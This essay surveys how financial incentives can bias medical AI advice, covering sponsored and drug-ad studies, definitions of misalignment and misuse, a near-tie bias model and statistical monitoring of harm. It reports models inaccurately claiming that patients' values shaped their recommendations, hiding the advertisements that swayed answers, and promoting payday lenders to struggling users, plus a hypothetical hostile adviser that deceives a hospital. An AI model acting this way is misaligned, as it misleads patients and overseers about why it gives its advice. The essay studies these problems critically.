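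The size of the original effect depends partly on how researchers measure it. Maier and colleagues had three AI models grade the same replies from the downloadable models, and the estimated sponsored rate ranged from 47 to 71 percent. The short request brought the rate close to zero with all three graders.

They also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth for one of the OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. In this model, the instruction to favour a sponsor mattered far more than the size of the commission, so a small payment might buy almost as much influence as a large one.

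The request is less useful in medicine than it sounds. It combines a neutral comparison with an instruction to choose by price, which a traveller can reasonably give when two flights have similar schedules. The man with back pain could request a table comparing a scan with waiting, but he would still have to decide how to weigh a missed tumour against an unnecessary scan. He would also need to know that the table included every reasonable option.

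Both studies found a more serious problem with harmful products. The researchers described a user in financial trouble and prompted the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. In Wu's study, every model except Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them at least 60 percent of the time. In the replication, the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues argue that asking for a comparison wouldn't protect such a user, but they tested that request only on flights.

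### Drug advertisements and clinical questions

The most direct medical test appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Sometimes they placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case, without changing the patient's details or the treatment options.

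Across 258,559 responses, models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the advertisement and 47.6 percent of the time with it. If the same shift occurred in practice, about one in eight answers would change. In four cases, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

Many of these changes were from one appropriate treatment to another. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but it makes the influence as hard to notice as in the back-pain case.

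The study did not examine whether doctors or patients would follow the advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) provides some evidence that they might. In a field experiment, patients who could use a chatbot before seeing a doctor were less likely to receive a prescription than patients who couldn't. The chatbot had no sponsor, and its influence would tend to reduce drug sales. But the result shows that a tendency in a chatbot's advice can affect what a doctor prescribes, even when only the patient uses the chatbot. The researchers do not claim that the patients' health improved.

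### What patients want and what models say about it

A patient might hope to protect herself by telling the model what matters to her. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how much difference this makes. He gave four models two cases, one involving cancer treatment and the other chest discomfort. Each case appeared once with no stated preference and 12 times with a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Basu measured their response as:

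*sensitivity = size of the change in rating ÷ 4*

The largest possible change is four points, so a move from 4 to 3 gives a sensitivity of 0.25. Average sensitivity ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu also describes this range as 3 to 7 percent of the maximum, but his index implies 13 to 27 percent. DeepSeek-R1 always moved in the expected direction, while Gemini 3 Pro did so five times out of eight.

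Before the patient said anything, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, compared with 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. If these ratings are comparable, the hospital's choice of model could affect the advice more than the patient's stated wishes.

Yet in every trial with a stated preference, every model reported acknowledging the patient's values. Three of the four also reported every time that those values had influenced the recommendation. DeepSeek-R1, which changed its recommendations most, reported an influence in 95 percent of trials. Requiring GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not make it more responsive to them.

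A small change in a recommendation isn't necessarily wrong. Someone with chest discomfort who dislikes medical treatment may still need the same urgent tests, and Basu had no independent judgement of how much each recommendation should have changed. He also ran each combination only once and relied on the models' own ratings. The study is too small to rank the models, but it is a good reason not to treat "I considered your preferences" as evidence that the preferences changed the recommendation.

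Explanations can also omit what changed the answer. In a subset of the Mount Sinai responses where models wrote freely, only 29.9 percent explicitly mentioned the advertisement, so a doctor reading them would usually not have learned that one was present. Models repeated the advertisement's information or claims more often than they mentioned it. Comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the advertisement would reveal more than asking for an explanation.

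### Who pays for the answers

Advertising has already reached general chatbots. Google added it to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to Maier and colleagues. When OpenAI announced the test, it said advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive topics such as health.

Whether that separation works depends on what the model reads. An advertisement added after an answer is generated can't change that answer, but it could change the next one if its text becomes part of the conversation that the model reads. Even if the text is kept separate, fine-tuning or the choice of sources could still introduce commercial influence.

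Search tools for clinicians are especially valuable to advertisers because the people who use them write prescriptions. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of US doctors use OpenEvidence, which answers questions using the medical literature. Investors recently valued the company at $15 billion. CNBC reported in 2025 that the service was free for doctors and earned its revenue from advertising.

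In December 2026, OpenEvidence began letting every US hospital connect the tool to its records system for free, as Hughes reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (2026). Its answers can now appear where Practice Fusion's alerts did, in the patient's record while the doctor is deciding what to do. This similarity isn't evidence that sponsors influence OpenEvidence's answers, and the Mount Sinai results can't settle the question because they cover other models, from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A hospital that accepts the free connection could ask whether advertising text ever reaches the model, whether sponsors have any say over its sources, and whether its recommendations stay the same when the advertisements are removed.

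## What counts as misalignment when every option is defensible

The drug advertisements in the Mount Sinai study often moved models from one appropriate treatment to another. Calling that change misalignment requires a standard for choosing among appropriate treatments, and several exist. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out that an AI system could align with a person's instructions, intentions, interests or values, the preferences their choices reveal, or the preferences they would ideally have. These can differ even when the system serves one person. Treatment advice affects at least a doctor, a patient and whoever pays, and in *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) argues that aligning AI with human intentions gives too little guidance when a system deals with several parties.

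### Seven standards and two patients

Two invented cases show where the standards differ. A man has had back pain for two weeks, with no signs of a tumour or infection, and his hospital's software recommends an MRI now. Margaret, 82, is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing facility. Her insurer's software recommends ending coverage on day 17, while her therapists would keep her until day 21. Competent clinicians could defend following or rejecting either recommendation.

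Suppose the man wants the scan because the uncertainty keeps him awake, but patients like him do slightly better on average if they wait. Suppose Margaret wants to go home, but patients like her do slightly better on average if they stay. The table applies seven standards to the two recommendations and adds a few more invented details.

| Standard | Scanning the man now | Ending Margaret's coverage on day 17 |
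|---|---|---|
| The patient's own preferences | Acceptable: he wants the scan | Acceptable: she wants to go home |
| Best expected health | Slightly wrong | Slightly wrong |
| The standard of care | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The coverage contract | Wrong: his plan covers a scan only after four weeks | Wrong: her plan covers daily skilled care, which she still needs |
| Earlier human practice | Acceptable: doctors at his hospital used to scan half of such patients | Wrong: similar patients used to stay 21 days |
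| The objective disclosed to the patient | Wrong: the hospital said the software considers only his health | Acceptable: the insurer said the software limits costs |
| Fair use of shared resources | Wrong: sicker people are waiting for the scanner | Acceptable: a sicker person needs the bed |

Basu relied on the first standard when he described it as a form of misalignment for models to acknowledge a patient's values but barely change their advice. Preferences are hard to measure, though. Yu and colleagues describe a method called the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living with a condition for certain and taking a gamble with a chance *p* of normal health and a chance 1 − *p* of death. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference. If the man reaches that point when *p* is 0.95, life with his back pain is worth 0.95 to him, on a scale where death is 0 and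 normal health is 1. The answers depend on how the interviewer presents the choice, so an institution that controls the presentation can influence the preference as well as the advice. The man might want the scan less if someone first told him that a harmless finding could worry him.

Judging options by best expected health still requires someone to decide how much pain, risk and independence count, even though that standard seems more objective. Medical ethics commonly works with four values, which it deliberately doesn't rank: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm and being fair to others. Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians label which of these values each option in their 50 dilemmas promoted or violated. Pairs of physicians gave the same label only 59 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value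 at all, and few were about whether it promoted or violated that value.

The standard of care can't be used to detect institution-serving bias among defensible options, because all of them meet it. A hospital could send every borderline patient for the better-paid option without breaching the standard. The coverage contract is a much clearer test, and the contract claims are among those that survived in the nH Predict lawsuit. But an insurer writes its own contract, and a system can follow it exactly while denying care that would have helped.

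Earlier human practice gives a measurable baseline, but it is a poor guide to what patients need because payment methods influenced doctors long before software did. If nursing facilities earn more from longer stays, Margaret's predecessors may have stayed too long. Doctors' own beliefs about appropriate treatment matter even more. Research cited by Chandak and colleagues found that these beliefs predict regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives do. A system that departs from local habit may therefore be correcting it.

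Judging a system by whether it follows its disclosed objective catches deception but little else. An insurer that openly says its software limits costs passes, no matter how aggressively the software limits them. This standard also favors vague disclosures, since almost any recommendation is consistent with a promise to "support appropriate care".

The patient's interest remains the best starting point, because the patient lives with the result and usually can't check the advice. A reasonable way to define that interest is as what the patient would choose, within the range that medicine allows, after hearing the options from someone with no stake in the answer. Under this definition, Margaret would probably be allowed to go home, and the man might decide to wait. In other cases the choice of standard hardly matters. For the woman in Wisconsin with the shattered shoulder, ending coverage when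 the insurer did would be hard to justify under any standard of patient care.

### Disobedience, obedience and drift

Suppose a clinic moves from fee-for-service to capitation but keeps its old treatment-advice software. The software still recommends early scans, which now lose the clinic money, so it no longer serves the clinic's interests. A second clinic instructs its software to favour the clinic's own scanner, and it does. A third clinic gives its software no instructions about money, but every month its staff keep whichever version led to the fewest unpaid bills. After a year, the software recommends more of the services that insurers readily pay for. Nobody at the third clinic intended this change, and bias in a model that predicts cost can likewise arise without intent.

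People might call all three systems misaligned, but they need different remedies. Training the software to follow instructions more faithfully would help the first clinic but make the second clinic's patients worse off. It would not help the third clinic's patients, because the problem there is how staff choose between versions.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as a system taking actions that it knows the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it, and structural risks come from incentives or culture with no single agent at fault. The second clinic's conduct is misuse if it breaks the vendor's rules. But if the vendor built the feature for this purpose, as Practice Fusion built its pain alert, the conduct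 is neither misuse nor misalignment, because the vendor and the clinic both got what they intended, at the patient's expense. The third clinic's drift looks like a mistake with a structural cause. The poor fit isn't surprising, since Google DeepMind designed these categories for severe risks from far more capable systems.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines misalignment more broadly, as disproportionately favouring one party at another's expense. The parties are the AI system, the user, the developer and society. A system that favours its developer over its user in this way is misaligned even if it does exactly what the developer wanted, and so is one that favours its user over society.

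This definition fits the second clinic much better, but its four parties don't quite match those in healthcare. The clinic bought the software but didn't develop it, its doctors use it, and the patient may never see it. If an insurer's reviewer is the user, Margaret counts only as a member of society. A version for healthcare would need to add the buyer and the patient as separate parties.

Both "misalignment" and "misuse" can therefore describe the second clinic, because its software is misaligned with the patient and its managers are using it wrongly. Calling the problem "misuse" identifies the people who chose the aim, but it can also suggest that they departed from the product's purpose, when they may have bought the product to pursue that aim.

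Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk that people will misuse powerful AI, though they think some approaches could avoid this. They are writing about catastrophes, but clinics face a small version of the same trade-off between misalignment and misuse, because software that follows a clinic's instructions perfectly will follow them even when they are bad for patients.

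### A model of near-ties

The following model is an illustration and doesn't estimate the size of any real bias. A system chooses between two options for each patient, one of which earns the institution more. Let *d* be the patient's benefit from the profitable option minus the benefit from the other one. An unbiased system picks the profitable option when *d* is above zero. A biased system adds a revenue term *r*, which is the extra revenue multiplied by the weight the system gives to money, and picks the profitable option when

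*d + r > 0*

The bias changes the recommendation only when *d* lies between −*r* and zero, where the profitable option is slightly worse for the patient. All other patients get the same recommendation as they would from an unbiased system.

Suppose *d* is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The chance that *d* falls between −*r* and zero is then *r*/2, and the patients whose choice switches lose *r*/2 on average. Multiplying these gives an average loss of *r*²/4 across all patients.

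| Revenue term | Choices that switch | Average loss for switched patients | Average loss across all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.0400 |

If each switch earns $500 and the system makes a million decisions a year, a revenue term of 0.1 would earn the institution $25 million a year. The average patient would lose one four-hundredth of the largest possible benefit, and few patients would have anything to complain about.

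Doubling the revenue term to 0.2 doubles the switches and the income but quadruples the loss to patients. The million patients lose a total of 2,500 units of benefit for the first $25 million in income and another 7,500 for the second. Someone who watches only the share of patients having scans would see it rise from 55 to 60 percent and might conclude that the problem had doubled. The harm grows faster than the number of switches because a stronger bias also affects patients who have more to lose.

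These results depend on the system estimating benefit correctly. If it underestimates how much pain matters to Margaret, a choice that looks like a near-tie may leave her much worse off. The results also depend on how many choices are near-ties. If every *d* lay between −0.5 and 0.5, a revenue term of 0.1 would switch 10 percent of choices instead of 5.

A biased system can still serve patients better than a less accurate doctor with no financial interest. Suppose the doctor can't tell which option is better when the benefits differ by less than 0.2, and picks at random. That affects 20 percent of patients, and half of them get the worse option at an average loss of 0.1, so the average loss across all patients is 0.01. This is four times the loss from the system with a revenue term of 0.1. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that handing over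 particular kinds of decision to a moderately misaligned system can be rational if the system is accurate enough, but that handing over every decision requires nearly perfect alignment. An institution could use this argument to defend a biased tool, although patients would do even better if the same tool had no revenue term.

### A hostile adviser

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a treatment adviser that may be far worse than a biased one. Suppose a hospital knows that 40 percent of its patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. It scores 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, −1 for each it treats who doesn't, and 0 for each it doesn't treat. The hospital gives an AI system a new fact about every patient that divides them into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and asks how that fact relates to the need for treatment.

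In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this, so the hospital's average score is 0.4. A hostile system could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report is consistent with everything the hospital knows. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6.

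Fudenberg and Liang's hospital protects itself by limiting what the system knows. If the new fact singles out just under 20 percent of patients, the system can influence only that group's treatment, so the best score is about 0.2 and the worst about −0.2. In this example, the hospital should share the more informative fact if it gives the worst case a weight below one-third, the less informative fact if the weight is between one-third and one-half, and nothing if the weight is higher.

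A system whose objective gives a small weight to revenue recommends what is best for the patient unless the options are close, when revenue can decide. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* assumes that a system is either fully aligned or fully misaligned, and its conclusion leaves "partial alignment" like this to later research.

Withholding information from the partly aligned system would probably be a poor defence. With less information about each patient, its estimates of benefit would cluster closer to zero, so the same revenue term would change more of its choices. The hospital in *Friend or Foe* also knows how many patients need treatment, but no such number exists for early back scans, because whether a patient needs one depends partly on the standard used.

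### When clinicians disagree

Goldberg and colleagues, who wrote the original back-pain example, also describe a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses nutritional supplements and hasn't increased how much she eats over the past 24 hours, but her weight has stayed stable since she arrived. Her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Of the clinicians who considered the case, 47 percent emphasised protecting her autonomy and 53 percent emphasised preventing imminent harm. Fourteen language models also split, with some recommending forced treatment and others deferring to her wishes or preferring to watch and wait.

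Nearly half of these clinicians would probably object to a model that always recommended the tube, and slightly more than half would probably object to one that never did. A model could match the clinicians' split by recommending the tube for 53 of every 100 identical patients, but then the women who had a tube placed against their will would be chosen at random.

Comparing models doesn't produce a right answer either. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 short ethical dilemmas, each asking whether to take a proposed action. Pairs of models agreed 79 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B, a small and older model, approved the action in 16.7 percent of its answers, while the other four approved it in 39 to 44 percent. The researchers deliberately set no correct answers, so the results can't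 show whether Llama was too cautious or the others too willing.

A panel of doctors provides a reference point, though not necessarily the right one. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to the four ethical values. Autonomy received a weight of 43.7 percent in the pooled choices of their 25 physicians, compared with between 6.1 and 12.8 percent for four of the 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Patients who care about making their own decisions have reason to worry about a gap that large. But the researchers recruited the panel mainly through US academic medical centres, and patients or doctors elsewhere might weigh autonomy differently.

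Developers could try to settle such cases by collecting many people's opinions, training on human ratings, or writing principles for the model to follow. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that none of these methods is enough where people reasonably disagree about morality, according to their research group's summary, MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). In their view, the methods neither justify believing a controversial answer nor give the developer the political legitimacy to impose it.

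A model can recommend something for a bad reason even when there is no right answer. Some of the 14 models raised concerns about liability, which are largely the hospital's concerns. One model might recommend the tube because the woman's heart could fail, and another because her family could sue. If a change in the law removed the hospital's liability, only the second would change its recommendation. A system can therefore be accused of favoring the institution if its advice would change when the institution's finances changed but nothing about the patient did. This definition doesn't require anyone to know whether the woman should have the tube.

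### Harm and the problem of comparison

A more familiar objection to bias is that it harms people. Under the most widely discussed philosophical account, as stated in *Harm* (Hanna 2015), an event is harmful overall for someone if that person would have been better off had it not happened. Suppose that in the near-tie model the scan is 0.06 worse for the man than waiting, and the revenue term is 0.1. The biased software recommends the scan when an unbiased version would have recommended waiting, so the bias leaves him 0.06 worse off.

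Whether the software made a difference to the patient depends on what we compare it with. We could compare it with an unbiased version, but the hospital might never have bought one. If the alternative was no software at all, his doctor might have ordered the scan anyway, in which case the software made no difference to him.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) build the choice of comparison into their definition of harm. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of wellbeing, and people may disagree about the default. They imagine a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than humans do but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. A human would probably have found the tumour, so the family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital says that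 using the software is the best policy overall, so the family should compare the death only with what could have happened under that policy.

The owner of an institution-serving system could use the same defence and say that patients as a group do better with the software than without it. In the example of the indecisive doctor, this would be true. The defence answers someone who wants to abandon the software altogether, but it doesn't justify including the revenue term.

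Ending coverage raises a further difficulty because the insurer withholds something instead of doing something to the patient. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) illustrates this problem with a set of golf clubs. If Alice decides not to give Bob the clubs, she hasn't harmed him, although he would have been better off with them. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural comparison is with a world in which she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. Margaret's position is similar to Bob's in the second case, because she and the government have already paid her insurer to cover the care she needs. The fair comparison is therefore with a stay that the insurer paid for.

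In another version, Alice steals Bob's clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened implies that Alice did him no harm. Most people would reject that conclusion. The same problem arises in healthcare because many institutions face the same incentives. An insurer shouldn't escape blame for ending Margaret's stay early just because a rival would have ended it on the same day.

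The philosopher Adam Wingårdh raises a deeper doubt in a paper whose abstract appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that he wouldn't have been. Suppose Margaret falls at home on day 19. If Wingårdh is right, there may be no fact about whether she would have been safe in the facility. One could still say that going home early raised her risk of falling. That claim is much easier to support with data from many patients.

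Another approach is to look for the wrong in the adviser's relationship with the patient instead of in the outcome. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the legal concept of a fiduciary, someone who has undertaken to act in another person's interest and on whom that person relies. A fiduciary owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties without making anyone worse off. If a trusted adviser secretly considers revenue, the patient has grounds for complaint even if the advice would otherwise have been the same.

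Lange's argument covers AI assistants that people rely on over long periods, and the duties fall on whoever controls the relevant part of the system. A health assistant that the man consults for months would probably qualify. A tool that his doctor consults once probably wouldn't, and an insurer's review software isn't presented to Margaret as being on her side. Legal scholars disagree about where these duties come from. Some treat them as terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained, which suggests that a patient could waive them after a clear disclosure. Lange leaves that dispute open but notes that fiduciary law often enforces an undertaking even when the contract disclaims it. The dispute could affect whether a patient who clicks through a long consent form is still owed these duties.

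### Is it wrong to save money?

Hospitals and insurers can object that this argument treats any concern for money as improper. Money pays for nurses and scanners, and a system that ignored costs would favour the patient it was serving over everyone else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* would also count that favouritism as misalignment if it was disproportionate.

The near-tie model supports part of this objection. Suppose the less costly option saves a health service $500 each time, and the system weights the saving to produce a term of 0.1. Over a million decisions, patients lose 2,500 units of benefit and the service saves $25 million. If it spends that money on care worth more than 2,500 units, patients gain overall. A sensible steward of a shared budget would prefer the less costly option when two are almost equally good.

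However, an institution may count only its own costs, while a steward would count everyone's. Suppose ending Margaret's stay four days early saves her insurer $2,000, but her daughter loses $900 in wages and the family pays $400 for help at home. The net saving is $700. Software that counts the full $2,000 gives the early discharge almost three times the weight it should, even if the insurer spends all of it on other patients.

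For the fee-for-service hospital, stewardship points in the opposite direction. If the hospital charges $800 for an MRI that costs $300 in staff time and equipment, it gains $500, but a steward would count the $300 against the scan. The hospital might reply that profitable scans keep its loss-making psychiatric ward open. The ward may well be worth paying for, but funding it this way means that some patients get scans they would have been slightly better off without, and nobody asks those patients whether they agree to this.

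Whether a weight on money is legitimate also depends on who chose it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests judging what is proportionate by principles chosen through a fair public process. A health service that debated and published the weight it gives to money would have a much stronger claim to stewardship than an insurer whose managers adjusted a threshold in private. Publication alone isn't enough, since CMS publishes how it rewards WISeR's vendors and the reward can still be too strong.

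Hospitals don't yet have an agreed way to weigh patients' health against money. Medical Economics (2026) describes Total Mission Value, a proposed framework for making AI decisions reflect a hospital's mission. It has no validated measures and no method for weighing the competing priorities of different groups, and nobody has tested it across institutions. A hospital that defends its software as good stewardship may therefore be unable to say how much health it was willing to give up for each dollar.

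## Why deaths are easier to detect than a small shift in care

A hospital can count how many of its patients died even if it can't measure how much health it gave up for each dollar. The methods for monitoring deaths come from Second World War weapons factories, as Spiegelhalter and Best explain in *Shipman's statistical legacy* (2004). A monitoring team needs a record of who died, an estimate of how many deaths to expect, and a rule for deciding when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

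### How an alarm for deaths works

Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has monitored deaths at England's acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Every hospital record has a code for where the patient went on discharge, including one for patients who died. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of dying from facts such as age, diagnosis, other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency. Each month the team compares actual with expected deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures.

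The comparison uses a running total called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, gives a widely used version:

*new total = old total + score, or zero if the result is negative*

*score if the patient dies = log(R ÷ (1 − p + Rp))*

*score if the patient survives = log(1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp))*

Here *p* is the patient's expected risk of death and *R* is the increase in the odds of death that the team wants to detect. If *R* is 2, a doubling, the total rises by 0.67 when a patient with a 2 percent risk dies and falls by 0.02 when she survives. For a frail patient with a 20 percent risk, a death adds only 0.51 and a survival subtracts 0.18, so surgeons aren't penalized for accepting difficult cases. Because the total never drops below zero, years of good results can't offset a recent decline. With an alarm threshold of 3, five deaths among patients with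 a 2 percent risk would set off the alarm if no more than 18 survivors came between them.

The Imperial team sets its thresholds so that a trust with normal results has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each year for any one diagnosis or procedure. The team keeps more than 16,000 running totals, one for each of 122 diagnosis and procedure groups at about 135 trusts, so chance alone should produce 16 or 17 alarms a year. Cecil and colleagues estimate that up to 49 of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013 were false alarms. After an alert, the national regulator usually asks the trust to audit the case notes of the patients concerned to check for problems with their care.

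### Bristol and Shipman

Two English scandals led statisticians to ask how early such an alarm could have sounded. One concerned children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999) compared Bristol with 11 other centres for the public inquiry. Between 1991 and March 1995, 14 percent of open operations in Bristol ended in death, against an age-adjusted 7 percent elsewhere. Bristol had 62 deaths, about 34 more than a typical centre would have had.

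The other concerned Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) whom police arrested in 1998. By 2004 a public inquiry had confirmed that he killed 215 of his patients, most of them older women.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a test closely related to the CUSUM to the old records. For Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery came out. For Shipman, it could have done so in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the records and comparison group used. Spiegelhalter and Best call the 1985 date theoretical, because nobody at the time had data on deaths among each GP's patients.

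Monitoring would also have flagged innocent doctors. In a trial of the CUSUM on 1993 to 1999 data for 1,009 GPs, 12 GPs crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures.

But investigators could find out what the numbers meant by examining each death. A statistical review put Shipman's excess deaths among patients over 64 at 175 women and 49 men, and the inquiry later confirmed almost exactly that number of victims. Investigators have no such list of cases to check when the excess is in refused scans.

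The same kind of test works on routine American data. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied it to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The test flagged high mortality six times, across three hospitals, while the state's public reports flagged it five times, across two.

### How AI evaluations grade severe harm

Developers of medical AI can't wait for deaths to accumulate, so researchers give models written cases and assess what might happen to a patient if a doctor followed the models' advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, with 100 cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, plus ten variants of each case with irrelevant details changed.

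For every case, the researchers listed the tests, drugs, referrals and other steps that a doctor might plausibly consider, which came to 4,249 steps in total. Three physicians independently rated each step from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the step out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Steps rated 4 to 6 have an uncertain balance of benefit and harm, so they get no harm grade. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged it severe. An AI grader then matches each model's advice to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

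The current results, from mid-2026, focus on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, with the clinical tools at the safer end. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. The harm percentages describe what could happen if someone treated the advice as complete, in cases chosen for the benchmark, so they aren't injury rates.

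NOHARM carefully measures the kind of failure that can kill a patient, but it barely measures bias that serves the institution. Its instructions told physicians to rate only medical harm to the patient and to ignore harm to finances or to the health system. Wu and colleagues say that many wasteful steps fall in the uncertain range. The physicians could also mark two steps as equivalent alternatives, so if a hospital earned more from one of two equivalent scans, a model that always chose that scan would lose no points.

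Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, come closer by scoring unnecessary care, which they call overburden, separately from harm. They asked five models whether patients could look after themselves at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. All five models are now old, and nobody had given them a financial reason to favour more care, but a hospital paid by fee-for-service would have gained from this tendency.

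The method works where physicians agree. It treats the majority view of three physicians as correct, so if two would send the man with back pain home and one would scan him, a recommendation to scan counts as an error. A hospital could fairly reply that one competent doctor in three supported the scan.

### How many patients it takes

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a quick way to estimate how many patients a comparison needs. For two percentages, it becomes:

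*n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ Δ²*

*n* is the number of patients in each of two groups, *p* is the average of the two rates and *Δ* is the difference between them. A study of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of *Δ* at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the chance of detection. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many patients.

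Suppose deaths after an operation rise from 2 to 3 percent. To detect the rise, a study would need about 3,900 patients in each group it compares (16 × 0.025 × 0.975 ÷ 0.01², where 0.025 is the average death rate and 0.01 is the rise).

Suppose an insurer's new software lowers approvals from 90 to 87 percent. Detecting that drop would take only about 1,800 patients in each group. Medicare Advantage insurers together make around 145,000 prior authorization decisions a day, so in this example anyone with a large insurer's records could detect the drop very quickly, and more easily than the deaths.

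The effect on patients' health is much harder to see. Suppose each additional refusal raises a patient's risk of returning to hospital from 15 to 25 percent, which is a serious harm. Only three patients in 100 get an additional refusal, so the average risk rises by 0.3 percentage points, from 15 to 15.3 percent. Detecting that increase takes about 230,000 patients in each group.

If an analyst knew which patients the software had affected, about 260 in each group would be enough. But the insurer now refuses 13 of every 100 requests, ten of which it would have refused anyway, and the records don't show which three are the additional refusals. The harm per refusal may also be smaller than in this example, since in the near-tie model the patients whose care changes are those who would lose least from the change. If each additional refusal added 5 points of risk instead of 10, the study would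 need about 910,000 patients in each group.

The formula also assumes that patients are independent of one another and that the analyst makes only one comparison. Patients of the same hospital or insurer have a lot in common, which raises the number of patients needed. Checking hundreds of services at once also raises it, as the Imperial team found with its thousands of running totals.

### When the data are large enough

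Large insurers and government programmes have records on this scale. But the UCSF scribe study covered 1.2 million visits and still couldn't distinguish upcoding from accurate coding, and more visits wouldn't have helped.

A regulator could also detect the fall in approvals by keeping a running total of refusals, and the alarm would sound soon after the insurer switched on its software. But the alarm would show only that approvals had fallen. The regulator cannot call that fall wrong without a standard for which requests deserved approval, whereas a rise in deaths is bad on almost any view.

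A regulator would also have to show that the change caused the harm. Suppose it compares 230,000 members from before the change with 230,000 from after it and finds the 0.3-point rise in readmissions. The same rise would appear if three more members in every 100 had developed a condition that adds 10 points of risk, a problem statisticians call confounding. Adjusting for recorded illnesses helps only if the records are complete, and Spiegelhalter warned the Bristol inquiry that no method could fully separate unmeasured differences between patients from differences between hospitals. But Bristol's death rate was double that of other centres, and he thought the usual risk factors were unlikely to explain so large a gap. A slightly older membership could easily explain a 0.3-point rise in readmissions.

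Billing software can raise bills, and it can also hide excess deaths by distorting the adjustment itself. Suppose a hospital had 30 deaths when 25 were expected from its patients' records, an excess of 20 percent. If coding software then added enough illnesses to those records to raise the expected number to 30, the excess would disappear without any patient being better off.

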